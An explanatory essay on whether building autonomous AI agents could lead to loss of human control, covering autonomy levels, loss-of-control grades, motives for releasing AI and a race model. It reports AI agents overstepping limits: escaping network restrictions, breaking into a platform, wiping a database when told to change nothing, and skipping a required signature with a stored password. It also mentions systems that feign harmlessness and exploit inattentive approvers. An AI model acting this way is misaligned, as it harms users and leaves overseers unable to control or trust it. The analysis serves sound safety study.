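# Whether deliberately building autonomous AI could lead to loss of human control

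## What autonomy, oversight and loss of control mean

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It may be brief and easy to undo, or permanent. Samuel Butler raised this worry in his novel *Erewhon* in 1872, before computers existed. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on how to respond to such events, notes that the computing pioneer Alan Turing cited Butler's book on the subject. Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good, two other founders of the field, also wrote about it.

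A common objection is that a machine has no independence unless somebody builds it in. On this view, a program does what its makers set it up to do, so it could escape their control only if they had first made it able to. This raises the questions of whether someone must design independence into AI before it can escape human control and, if so, whether anyone will do so.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three different cases as one. Someone might build a system to be independent of everyone, including its maker, so that it holds its own money, pays for its own computing and takes orders from nobody. Far more often, someone builds a system to work unsupervised on a task that a user has chosen, such as fixing a program or paying bills. A system might also come to act independently although nobody designed it to, as in most films about AI. In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*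 (2015), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy judged the film version, in which machines become self-aware and rebel, to be probably the least likely path to dangerous AI.

Software built to be independent of everyone has started to appear. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, points to two projects, Conway and Moltbook, as evidence that existing systems can act with a high degree of autonomy, even earning cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. It adds that people could lose control of AI simply because somebody decides to release such a system. But AI that works unsupervised on a user's task matters most for the objection, because independence is what the product offers, and people can want that without being malicious or eccentric.

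### How a language model becomes an agent

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages, and reacting to the results. UN News (2026) describes agents as systems that can increasingly plan tasks, use digital tools and finish complex assignments with little or no human oversight. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that is trained on vast amounts of text and generates text in response to the text it is given. On its own, such a model runs only when it receives a request.

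To make an agent, a programmer wraps the model in ordinary software called scaffolding. Somebody writes a goal in plain words, such as "pay the supplier invoices due this week." The scaffolding sends the model that goal and a list of tools, such as a mail program, a web browser and a connection to the company's bank. The model replies with text that names a tool and fills in the details. The scaffolding runs the tool, adds the result to the record of the job, and sends the whole record back to the model for the next step. This loop continues until the model's reply marks the task as finished or the job reaches a limit on steps, time or money. Memory, usually a set of files the agent can read and write, carries information from one job to the next. Permissions determine which of the requested actions the scaffolding carries out.

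People choose all of these parts. They write the goal, set the limit on the loop, connect the tools, decide what the memory keeps and grant the permissions. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish affordances, which are the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world, from permissions, which are its authorisations to use them. For example, the bank connection is an affordance, and the right to send up to £500 through it without a signature is a permission. The researchers advise following the old computer-security rule of least privilege, which is to grant the minimum that the task needs.

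A programmer can set quite precise limits on what an agent is free to do and still not know how it will act within them, because developers train a model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by an international team of experts, points out that developers cannot fully predict or control what training produces. Researchers call it misalignment when a system pursues something other than what the people responsible for it intend.

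Many philosophers use "autonomy" to mean something more demanding than this. In *Autonomy*, a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*, the philosopher Michael Wheeler starts from Margaret Boden's analysis, which measures a system's autonomy by three aspects of control: how far its past experience has shaped the mechanisms behind its behaviour, how far those mechanisms arose from within instead of from an outside design, and how far the system can reflect on them and change them. Wheeler argues that a fully autonomous agent must also be able to arrive at its own life-plan and revise it in the light of experience. He contrasts this with a milder sense, in which people cede significant control to a system within its domain, as they do with self-driving cars and autonomous weapons.

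The objection relies heavily on the demanding sense of autonomy. Wheeler suggests that a hostile superintelligence looks plausible only if the machine can form a life-plan. If every loss of control required this, the danger would depend on hard questions about selfhood and perhaps consciousness. Bengio and colleagues instead list capabilities that could enable loss of control, such as planning, deception and evading oversight. They define each purely by a system's observable outputs and their effects, without assuming anything about what the system experiences. This seems the better requirement, because a system that works around its restrictions is no easier to stop if someone else gave it its goal.

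Serious harm needs even less than that, as one of Wheeler's own examples shows. In Tempe, Arizona, a self-driving car that Uber was testing struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The software detected her six seconds before impact and classed her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. About one second before impact, it determined that emergency braking was needed. The car could not brake automatically in an emergency because the engineers feared that false alarms would make it behave erratically, and the safety driver did not prevent the collision. The car had no life-plan, and engineers had decided what it could do alone, but none of them had intended the result.

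### From operator to observer

In the engineering sense, autonomy is how far a system acts without a person choosing or approving each step. It has nothing to do with free will. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines five levels of autonomy by the role the design leaves to the user. Suppose a company owes a supplier £4,800 and has an AI agent to help its bookkeeper.

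1. At the lowest level the user is an operator. The bookkeeper opens the invoice, asks the agent to check the arithmetic, and enters the payment by hand. The agent may offer suggestions but carries none of them out unasked.
2. At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan and the bookkeeper edits it. While the agent matches the invoice to the order and the delivery note, the bookkeeper rings the supplier about a disputed item. The bookkeeper can take over the agent's share at any moment.
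3. At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent runs the job and asks for advice, for example on which budget should bear the cost. The bookkeeper can comment, pause the work and request changes, but may have no means of taking over directly.
4. At level 4 the user is an approver. The agent does everything up to the payment itself and turns to the bookkeeper only for a password, for help with an obstacle it cannot get past, or for a signature on a consequential step.
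5. At level 5 the user is an observer. The agent pays the bill. The bookkeeper can read the activity log, and has one control left, an emergency switch that shuts off everything the agent is doing.

The same model with the same tools could do this job at any of the five levels, and the essay's central claim is that autonomy is therefore a deliberate design decision, separate from capability. Autonomy is also separate from the range of actions a system's tools allow. A program with access only to a calculator can run unsupervised for months, while an agent with access to the whole web can stop for approval before every step. The first half of the objection is therefore right, because somebody does choose this kind of autonomy. That choice can look very ordinary, since moving the agent from level 4 to level 5 may only require ticking a box in a settings menu.

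In practice, those top two levels can differ little. A bookkeeper who gets forty requests for approval a day may stop reading them. The essay lists such rubber-stamping as an unsolved problem, along with the possibility that a misaligned agent could exploit a user's inattention to get risky actions through. It adds that when an agent needs only a single click to produce some result, the risk is much the same as if it needed none. It concludes that the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases. The exceptions are work so complex that a user's interventions would make it worse, and agents confined to a sandbox, a closed computing environment with limited access to the outside.

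A scale like this measures granted autonomy, the freedom of action that builders or users intended a system to have. It does not measure what an agent does beyond that. Suppose the accounts agent, set to level 4, finds a stored password and pays the £4,800 without waiting for a signature. It is still a level 4 agent by design, but it has taken an unsanctioned action, one that the people responsible did not authorise. Agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests went much further in mid-2026, getting past network restrictions with no human directing the individual steps, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The brief is by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established.

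Human oversight should catch such an action. It is people's practical ability to see what a system is doing, judge it, and correct or stop it in time. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes what this requires using cybernetics, the study of control in machines and organisms. Control is a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, and whoever holds it needs enough capacity, including reaction time, to deal with whatever gets in the way. People overseeing the bookkeeper at level 5 have a log for sensing and a switch for intervening. But if the log records three hundred payments an hour, too many for them to check, or if the money leaves the bank before anyone reads the entry, oversight has failed even though the switch works.

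### Degrees of losing control

Official definitions of loss of control share a core idea but differ on how severe the loss must be. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), counts any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses nearly the same test. Bengio and colleagues set a stricter one, requiring that one or more systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible.

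Stix and colleagues describe a case on which the two standards differ. A coding system wiped an entire production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. Its users had plainly failed to direct it reliably, so this arguably counts as loss of control on the European wording. It does not count on the wording of the International AI Safety Report, because people easily regained control. Stix and colleagues used the report's 2025 edition, which said "no clear path to regaining control" and left it unclear whether loss of control included cases where recovery was possible but extremely costly. The 2026 edition includes those cases. The Singapore agenda keeps the older phrase, while *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* bases its whole emergency response scheme on the distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible".

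The broad reading has the merit of catching early warnings. Its cost is that one term then covers a deleted database and the end of the species, which is why grades help. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in them, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to put a price on. They placed each by severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and by persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and from the result they drew three grades:

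- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. Its ceiling is about $1.4 billion in damage, an inflation-adjusted version of the loss at which the US Department of Homeland Security treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering. People can still contain it, with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
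- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

An accounts agent that pays one invoice twice is a deviation. If thousands of firms ran the same agent and it emptied their accounts over a weekend, that could well be a bounded loss of control. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between these categories are looser than a dollar figure suggests. A more serious weakness is that they used the same economic estimate for both severity and persistence, so their chart cannot distinguish a mild, permanent loss from a terrible one that ends in a week. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* points out that an irreversible loss need not mean extinction. It could leave humanity alive but marginal, and if society were still prosperous, that loss would be hard to place on a scale of economic damage.

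The grades also mostly address active loss of control, in which a system works against human direction, for instance by hiding what it does or resisting shutdown. In passive loss of control, people stop exercising control, or cannot exercise it, though no system resists. Bengio and colleagues class over-reliance on AI for important decisions as passive, and their chapter on loss of control covers only the active kind; the Singapore agenda includes both. After several years at level 5, the company with the accounts agent might have nobody left who knows which suppliers are genuine or how to pay one by hand, even though the agent never disobeyed. Chin and colleagues go further, defining control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. They also treat control as relative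 to who holds it and at what level, so a bookkeeper may lose control of the payments while the finance director keeps control of the budget.

Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for active loss of control. The system must be capable of undermining human control, it must have a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and people must have deployed it somewhere that gives it, or lets it gain, the necessary access and opportunity. Developers pursue capability deliberately because it is useful. The propensity could come from someone who designs or instructs a system to undermine control, but the more common concern is unintended misalignment. Deployment is a human decision about how critical the surrounding systems are, what the agent can reach and what it may do there. Stix and colleagues add that misalignment is not necessary, since a malfunction in a system with enough access and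 power could set off the same chain of events. Loss of control can therefore happen without anyone designing for it, though someone still has to grant the system freedom or leave an opening for it.

Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, says the OpenAI episode of 2026 combined a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel does not estimate how likely severe loss of control is to follow.

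### On purpose and by mistake

The best-known attempt to sort these causes is Yampolskiy's 2015 paper. Its matrix classifies dangerous AI systems by how they became dangerous and at what stage.

| | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | Weapons, criminal software, sabotage by an insider | Bugs, design errors, goals at odds with human values | A complete AI from an unknown source, such as a signal from space | A system that improves itself and stops abiding by its built-in rules |
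| After deployment | Hacking, harmful orders, activists who free a confined system | Undetected bugs, misread commands, badly thought-out orders | A hardware fault, such as a cosmic ray that flips one bit | An advanced self-improving system that strips out its safeguards or feigns harmlessness |

Yampolskiy thought the "on purpose" column was the most dangerous and the hardest to defend against, because a malicious designer can also build in every other kind of fault. He acknowledged that most of the problems he listed would fit several categories, and said he had put each in the one where it was most likely to occur.

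Deliberately building autonomous AI can lead to loss of control through causes that fall in more than one column of his matrix. "On purpose" there means that somebody wanted the danger, or at least the harmful act. The people who build an accounts agent want the autonomy but would be appalled by the danger. They grant its permissions deliberately but may word its goal carelessly, and if it could later rewrite its own software, part of the trouble would also belong in the last column. The matrix has no natural place for a property that people add knowingly and for good reasons, and that does damage only in combination with an error elsewhere. This matters for the objection, which assumes that whoever makes an AI independent must also be the one who makes it dangerous.

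Larger catalogues have the same difficulty. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks and classified by cause the 1,480 that had enough detail. It counted a risk as intentional if it was an expected outcome of pursuing a goal and as unintentional if the outcome was unexpected. Each category made up 35% of the risks, and for the other 30% or so the source did not make the intention clear. The repository attributed 42% of risks to AI systems, 38% to human decisions, and the remaining fifth or so to an interaction of the two or to no clear cause.

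The percentages measure how often writers have listed a kind of risk, so the tie does not show that design and accident are equally likely to cause harm. The repository has no data on probability or severity, and Slattery and colleagues have not yet tested whether outside coders would sort the entries the same way. Their method also allows each risk only one code for intent. An entry such as "engineers give an agent wide powers and it does something they never expected" describes both an intentional act and an unintentional result, but a coder has to pick one or file it under "other". Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks arise from human decisions and AI behaviour together, and that the frameworks they collected contain few attempts to explain how.

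## Why people build AI that acts on its own, and how far they have gone

One answer to fears of runaway AI is to confine any dangerous system, but this works only if the people who build it want to keep it confined. The researcher Kaj Sotala raised this problem in 2016 in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*. A cautious group that contains its own AI achieves little if another group later builds one and deliberately releases it. Most of the debate about confinement concerns a more complicated problem, whether a very capable system could escape by persuading somebody to let it out or by finding a security flaw.

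Sotala gave four reasons why somebody might deliberately build autonomous AI: economic benefit or competitive pressure, moral or philosophical conviction, confidence that the AI is safe, and desperation. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala's 2018 summary of a longer paper, adds criminal and terrorist purposes. Any one of these reasons would be enough, so removing one would still leave the others.

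Sotala was writing about artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. People face the same choice on a smaller scale with the agents they use now. When they connect an accounting agent to the bank, or remove the step where it asks for a signature, they release it a little, for some of the same reasons.

### Profit, competition and war

Economic gain is the motive with the most evidence. Sotala argues that businesses have always automated whatever they could because machines cut costs and often do the work better. A sufficiently capable AI could make a company's decisions faster, take in more information and avoid office politics, but only if managers let it run the company. Once one company does this, its rivals risk losing business unless they follow. Each company then has a reason to want AI that is more autonomous than its rivals' AI.

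Coding agents already support the commercial part of this argument. Claude Code, a product of the AI company Anthropic, writes, edits and runs software on its user's computer. By default, it used to ask the user to approve each action. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would skip that step from 14 August. A separate program, called a classifier, now checks each action and blocks it if it looks irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval. On the five-level scale of autonomy, this change moves the user's default role from approver towards observer.

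Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more code changes. Some of that difference may arise because teams that already produce a lot are more likely to switch, since they have the most to gain from fewer interruptions. Autonomy also lets work continue while people are away. At Nuro, a self-driving company, engineers leave research agents running overnight and review the finished code in the morning.

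Researchers at AI companies also value agents highly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how coding agents have changed work at the company, includes a survey of what research staff would give up to keep the best agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. The trade was hypothetical, so the figures are loose, but AI researchers rarely have enough computing power as it is.

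The effect of competition is harder to isolate. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined internal data at Anthropic between August and October 2026. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, within a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research. Staff told METR that research still advanced mainly with AI as an assistant, with few fully autonomous contributions. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) points out that the speed-up came after Anthropic's chief executive had called for the technology to slow down, and while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. This is consistent with a firm that would like to slow down but cannot risk doing so alone, though Anthropic might have pressed on even without rivals.

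Armed forces have a similar motive, although Sotala's evidence dates from 2012. Wallach and Allen reported then that the US military hoped to move the operators of robot weapons from "in the loop", where they order each potentially lethal action, to "on the loop", where they supervise and step in if something goes wrong. Human Rights Watch described missile defences that gave an operator only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. Sotala conceded that such systems are better called automatic than autonomous, because they carry out preprogrammed steps in a structured setting. They still show how the need for speed can reduce a person's role to a formality.

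Yoshua Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023) gives the same two groups as examples of people who could produce dangerous AI without meaning to. Militaries that want agents for cyberwar and companies that compete fiercely for market share may find that their systems work better with more autonomy. Bengio also describes how autonomy could spread even if nobody wanted it for its own sake. Thousands or millions of engineers and hackers make small changes to AI systems' code and instructions, then keep and share the versions that perform best. If the more autonomous versions perform better, for instance because they can collect information, autonomy spreads by selection.

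The comparison with evolution depends on the assumption about what people select for. Dog breeders have selected for obedience as well as strength and speed, and AI customers could do the same. Bengio's argument therefore shows that autonomy will spread if it is profitable. It doesn't settle whether autonomy is still profitable after accounting for the cost of accidents, which depends partly on who pays for them.

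### Other reasons to let AI act freely

People may also free an AI because they think it is safe. Sotala distinguishes confidence that a system is too weak to be dangerous from confidence that it has good values. In 2016, the belief that AI was too weak to be dangerous was widespread and reasonable, and researchers used no confinement safeguards. Auto mode relies on trust in an outside check on the system, a kind of confidence Sotala does not list.

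Anthropic has evidence for that trust. Its users approved 97% of the permission requests they saw, which suggests that many of them were approving without reading. The company then hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Each session included a permission request that showed a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after fifty or more requests.

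The company ran this study on its own product. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own code at stake, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. But data from real use also favor auto mode. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past it. These misses matter more if people respond to the new default by giving agents more to do. The study supports replacing a weak human check with a stronger automatic one, but it doesn't show how much unsupervised work the stronger check can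 justify.

Moral conviction is a less common motive. Sotala cites the philosopher David Gunkel, who has raised the question of moral rights for machines, and suggests that a designer might come to see an AI as something like a child and feel that it deserved to act for itself, even if the designer knew it had no equivalent of an ability to suffer. Bengio similarly describes researchers who want to build human-like entities, with emotions, human appearance or even consciousness. Evolution gave every animal a strong survival instinct, and an engineer who copied human nature faithfully could copy that instinct too. Bengio relies mostly on an observation about colleagues and a theme from science fiction, so it is hard to say how many people would try to build such entities.

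The closest current case is a dispute over what to do with a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, if somebody managed to build one that shared human values. It does not amount to releasing a system today. In December 2026 the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #197* that many people had come out against handing the future over to AI, and that many had also realised how strong the forces pushing towards a handover would be. He also describes a paper from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, which calls for engineering AI systems so that nobody could claim they deserve rights. Mowshowitz thinks this is a terrible idea, but the proposal makes little sense unless its supporters expect claims of AI rights to persuade somebody.

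Some people have gone further and built AI that is meant to answer to no owner. The Singapore research agenda's two examples, Conway and Moltbook, suggest that this requires few special components. An ordinary agent already does much of what such a system does, but on somebody's behalf. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use its models, found a group of agents that traded cryptocurrency for profit. Their autonomy scores averaged 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10, where 10 is the most independent, although Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real. A developer could make such an agent ownerless mainly by letting it keep the proceeds. Its running costs would still limit it, because an agent that earns less than it spends on computing will stop unless somebody subsidises it.

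Bengio's most direct case is about someone who wants to kill a great many people. Once anyone can get a recipe for dangerous autonomous AI, one such person with the skill and hardware to use it would be enough to cause mass harm. The motive could be anger, hatred or a psychotic episode. Such people are rare and usually lack the means, which protects everyone now. Building a nuclear weapon takes huge capital and expertise, but software is cheap to copy. Bengio also notes that people found ways round ChatGPT's restrictions within a few months, and that anyone can write new instructions for a model whose developer has published it.

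Bengio accepts that people won't necessarily build autonomous AI just because they can, and argues only that several different kinds of people might. He also said in 2023 that AI was not yet powerful or intelligent enough for the worst loss-of-control scenario.

Ordinary criminals fit the pattern less well. A thief wants to receive the money, so the agent must be willing to break the law but still obey the thief. In Anthropic's study, the riskiest group of actions involved planting backdoors, disguised as normal software features, to steal access keys. This group scored 6.0 out of 10 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. Anthropic suspects that many of these actions were safety tests, so they are weak evidence about criminals, but they do indicate that agents can already do this sort of work with little direction.

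Desperation is the hardest motive to test because it arises only in a crisis. Sotala, drawing on the economist James Miller, argues that someone who is dying or on the losing side of a war might free an AI they knew to be dangerous. If they care mostly about their own survival, a small chance that the AI saves them is better than near-certain death. A company about to lose a race can reason similarly.

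### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of competitive pressure, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has its own fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

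Each team values building a safe AI itself at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe AI at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, so a team does not mind who wins when *e* = 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the runner-up can overtake only with a safety level below *s* − *D*. It would choose a level just under that, and winning would have a value to it of about *s* − *D*. Letting the leader win has a value of *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up therefore does better by overtaking when *s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. This means the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake is *D*/*e*, or complete safety if its lead is at least *e*.

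With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader's safety is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to one half, safety doubles to 0.4 and the chance of disaster drops to 60%. At that point the runner-up has no reason to cut safety further, because overtaking would be worth 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to it, the same as letting the leader win (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2).

Armstrong and colleagues then averaged over all the leads that might arise, with each team's capability drawn at random between 0 and a number *µ*. A high *µ* means that skill matters much more than skimping on precautions. They also compared teams that know everyone's capability with teams that know only their own, and with teams that do not know even that. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

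| Teams | Enmity | *µ* | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams increase the risk here, while less enmity and a greater role for skill reduce it. Surprisingly, knowing where they stand can also lead teams to take more risk. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, as does a leader that can see a close rival behind it, whereas a team that knows nothing about its position has to choose one level of precaution for all cases.

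That finding raises a concern about a policy OpenAI now supports, which would require AI companies to publish measures of how much AI is speeding up their own research. If the model is right, each company would learn how close its rivals were and might cut precautions in response. But the model leaves out the public and regulators, who could use the same information to step in, so it cannot show whether publication would help overall.

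The model also leaves out other factors. Armstrong and colleagues mention that teams might hate some rivals more than others, be unsure of each other's capability or safety, or adjust to each other over time. The model also assumes a single race with a single winner, whereas real companies sell competing products side by side, release new ones every few weeks or months, and can learn from a rival's accident. In the model, precautions only slow a team down, but in practice they can also help sales, because a customer may refuse to buy an agent that deletes files. The model covers safety in general, so applying its result to autonomy requires assuming that giving an agent more freedom puts its developer ahead.

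The model therefore can't tell us the actual probability of a disaster. It does show that wanting to avoid a disaster is not enough to prevent one, because the teams cut their precautions even though none of them prefers a disaster to any other outcome. With full enmity, the runner-up is in the same position as Miller's dying man, since losing the race is as bad for it as the worst result of gambling.

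### How long agents can work alone

How much autonomy people give AI agents depends partly on what the agents can do with it. METR measures this with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, mostly in software, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

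The growth rate of METR's time horizons looks more reliable than their length in hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were off by as much as people typically differ.

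A model that succeeds half the time is also poorly suited to working unsupervised. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam examines agents' work inside AI companies, using a standard of 80% success. By that standard, agents can handle tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for researchers who set unclear or impossible tasks. Naam calculates that projections from benchmark scores give task lengths 33 to 41 times longer. Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, but many tasks in real work can't be marked that way.

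*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar result from the research group Epoch AI, which tested six models on tasks that its own staff do. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's capability index, but none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

These results are more compatible with METR's than they seem, because an agent can finish a day-long programming job with a clear goal and still fail at a short task that depends on unwritten knowledge of the office. OpenAI's own figures show similar variation. Its agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of the work of writing code for the systems that run finished models. From March to October 2026, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that its agents finished alone rose from 23% to 46%.

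People have handed a lot of work to AI agents without waiting for them to become reliable. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least sixteen, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article in the Russian technology outlet iXBT. Agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher every day, up from half a day. At list prices, the median researcher uses $2,400 worth of agents a day. A person with sixteen agents cannot follow what each one is doing, so most of the checking has to happen afterwards. Work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting, as TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes.

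### How much freedom users give them

Outside the AI companies, most agents still work on their own only for short periods. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted, and the median was about 45 seconds. The longest runs grew longer, however. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one run in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, before falling somewhat. The increase was steady and did not jump when Anthropic released new models. The company takes this as a sign that users were coming to trust the agent with longer jobs, and that existing models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them.

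Individual users also give AI more autonomy as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with no manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, that figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of runs, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic thinks they had changed how they supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something looked wrong. This is plausible, and watching may well be the better method for a long job, provided the user notices problems in time.

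The study also covered about a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. About 80% of the actions came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, which is reassuring as an average but still comes to about 8,000 actions in the sample. People had some part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler or searching for unknown security flaws.

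Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see whether a customer's staff reviewed the results later. The data are also already dated, because they end in early 2026, before auto mode became the default. By June, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users had used that mode or told the agent to stop asking before it ran commands. Almost half had written standing rules that allowed certain commands, and most of those rules were so broad that they effectively let the agent run anything.

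A growing number of people use AI agents. Anthropic found that the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with signs of agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025, and that its users spent an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code. But software accounts for nearly half of the agent actions in the company's larger sample, and no other field accounts for more than a few per cent. Programmers can usually test an agent's work and restore an earlier version if it fails. It is much less clear how much freedom people will give agents in medicine or finance, where mistakes are harder to reverse.

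### What holds autonomy back

The strongest commercial argument against giving AI too much autonomy is that malfunctions are expensive. In 2012 a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million. Sotala accepts that risks on this scale would restrain large, established companies, which have the most to lose. But a startup has little to protect, and an autonomous system may be its best chance of overtaking a bigger rival. Sotala adds that trading firms still trust software with enormous sums, so the prospect of a large loss does not stop everyone when the profits are large enough.

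Accidents can change how companies behave. Staff time spent on safety and alignment at OpenAI rose by 77% between January and September 2026, as the company hired new people and researchers moved over from other work. The growth picked up noticeably after July, when the company's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

Customers ask for control too. Anthropic at first left auto mode off for its large corporate clients so that their administrators could review it, and those clients can also disable it entirely. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant approval requests were driving its engineers to switch off the checks. Since then, about a tenth of Gusto's sessions have included at least one blocked action. Anthropic has the same incentive as its customers. Within the company, auto mode stopped Claude from shutting down processes across about two thousand computing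 units. The shutdown would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of expensive chips.

So the market does reward control. Companies keep building new safeguards, which counts against the view that competition will strip them all away. But most of the new safeguards also allow more autonomy. In the same announcement, Anthropic presents auto mode both as safer than manual approval and as a way to leave agents running for hours. Whether such safeguards make AI safer overall depends on how much more autonomy people give it as a result.

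Commercial pressure also works best when the company that takes the risk suffers the loss, as Knight Capital did. If an agent harms people who never bought it, its developer and its user may bear only part of the loss, or none. Bengio compares this to pollution, where some companies keep breaking the law because the fine is smaller than the profit. Legal liability can help by making companies pay for harm to outsiders, but only up to what they own, so a firm will still not be careful enough about an accident that would do far more damage than it could pay for.

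Market pressure also does little to prepare companies for failures that have not happened yet. Companies have learned to guard against deleted files and leaked passwords because these happen often and someone complains each time. They would get no such practice with a rare and very large loss of control. Until one occurred, companies that had spent money on preventing it would look no safer to customers than those that had not.

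## Whether an ordinary goal produces aims nobody assigned

People decide how much freedom an agent has, but they do not choose every aim it pursues. Someone who tells an accounts agent to pay the supplier invoices by Friday has not told it to look for the delivery notes, log in to the bank or ask a colleague for a missing order number. The agent has to work out those steps, and people use agents mainly for that reason. Bengio concludes that autonomy can arise from goals that people set, because a system that has to figure out how to reach a goal must form its own subgoals.

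Most subgoals are things the user would have asked for anyway. Problems arise when a subgoal helps with the task but the user would have forbidden it. In one of Bengio's extreme examples, an AI asked to fix climate change might design a virus that kills much of humanity, because people are the main obstacle and the request did not make clear what counts as harm. The accounts agent does the same kind of thing on a small scale when it finds a stored password and skips the signature. Nobody gave it that aim, but skipping the signature gets the invoice paid by Friday.

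In this sense, autonomy need not be designed. An agent can acquire a harmful aim that nobody designed while still pursuing the goal it was assigned.

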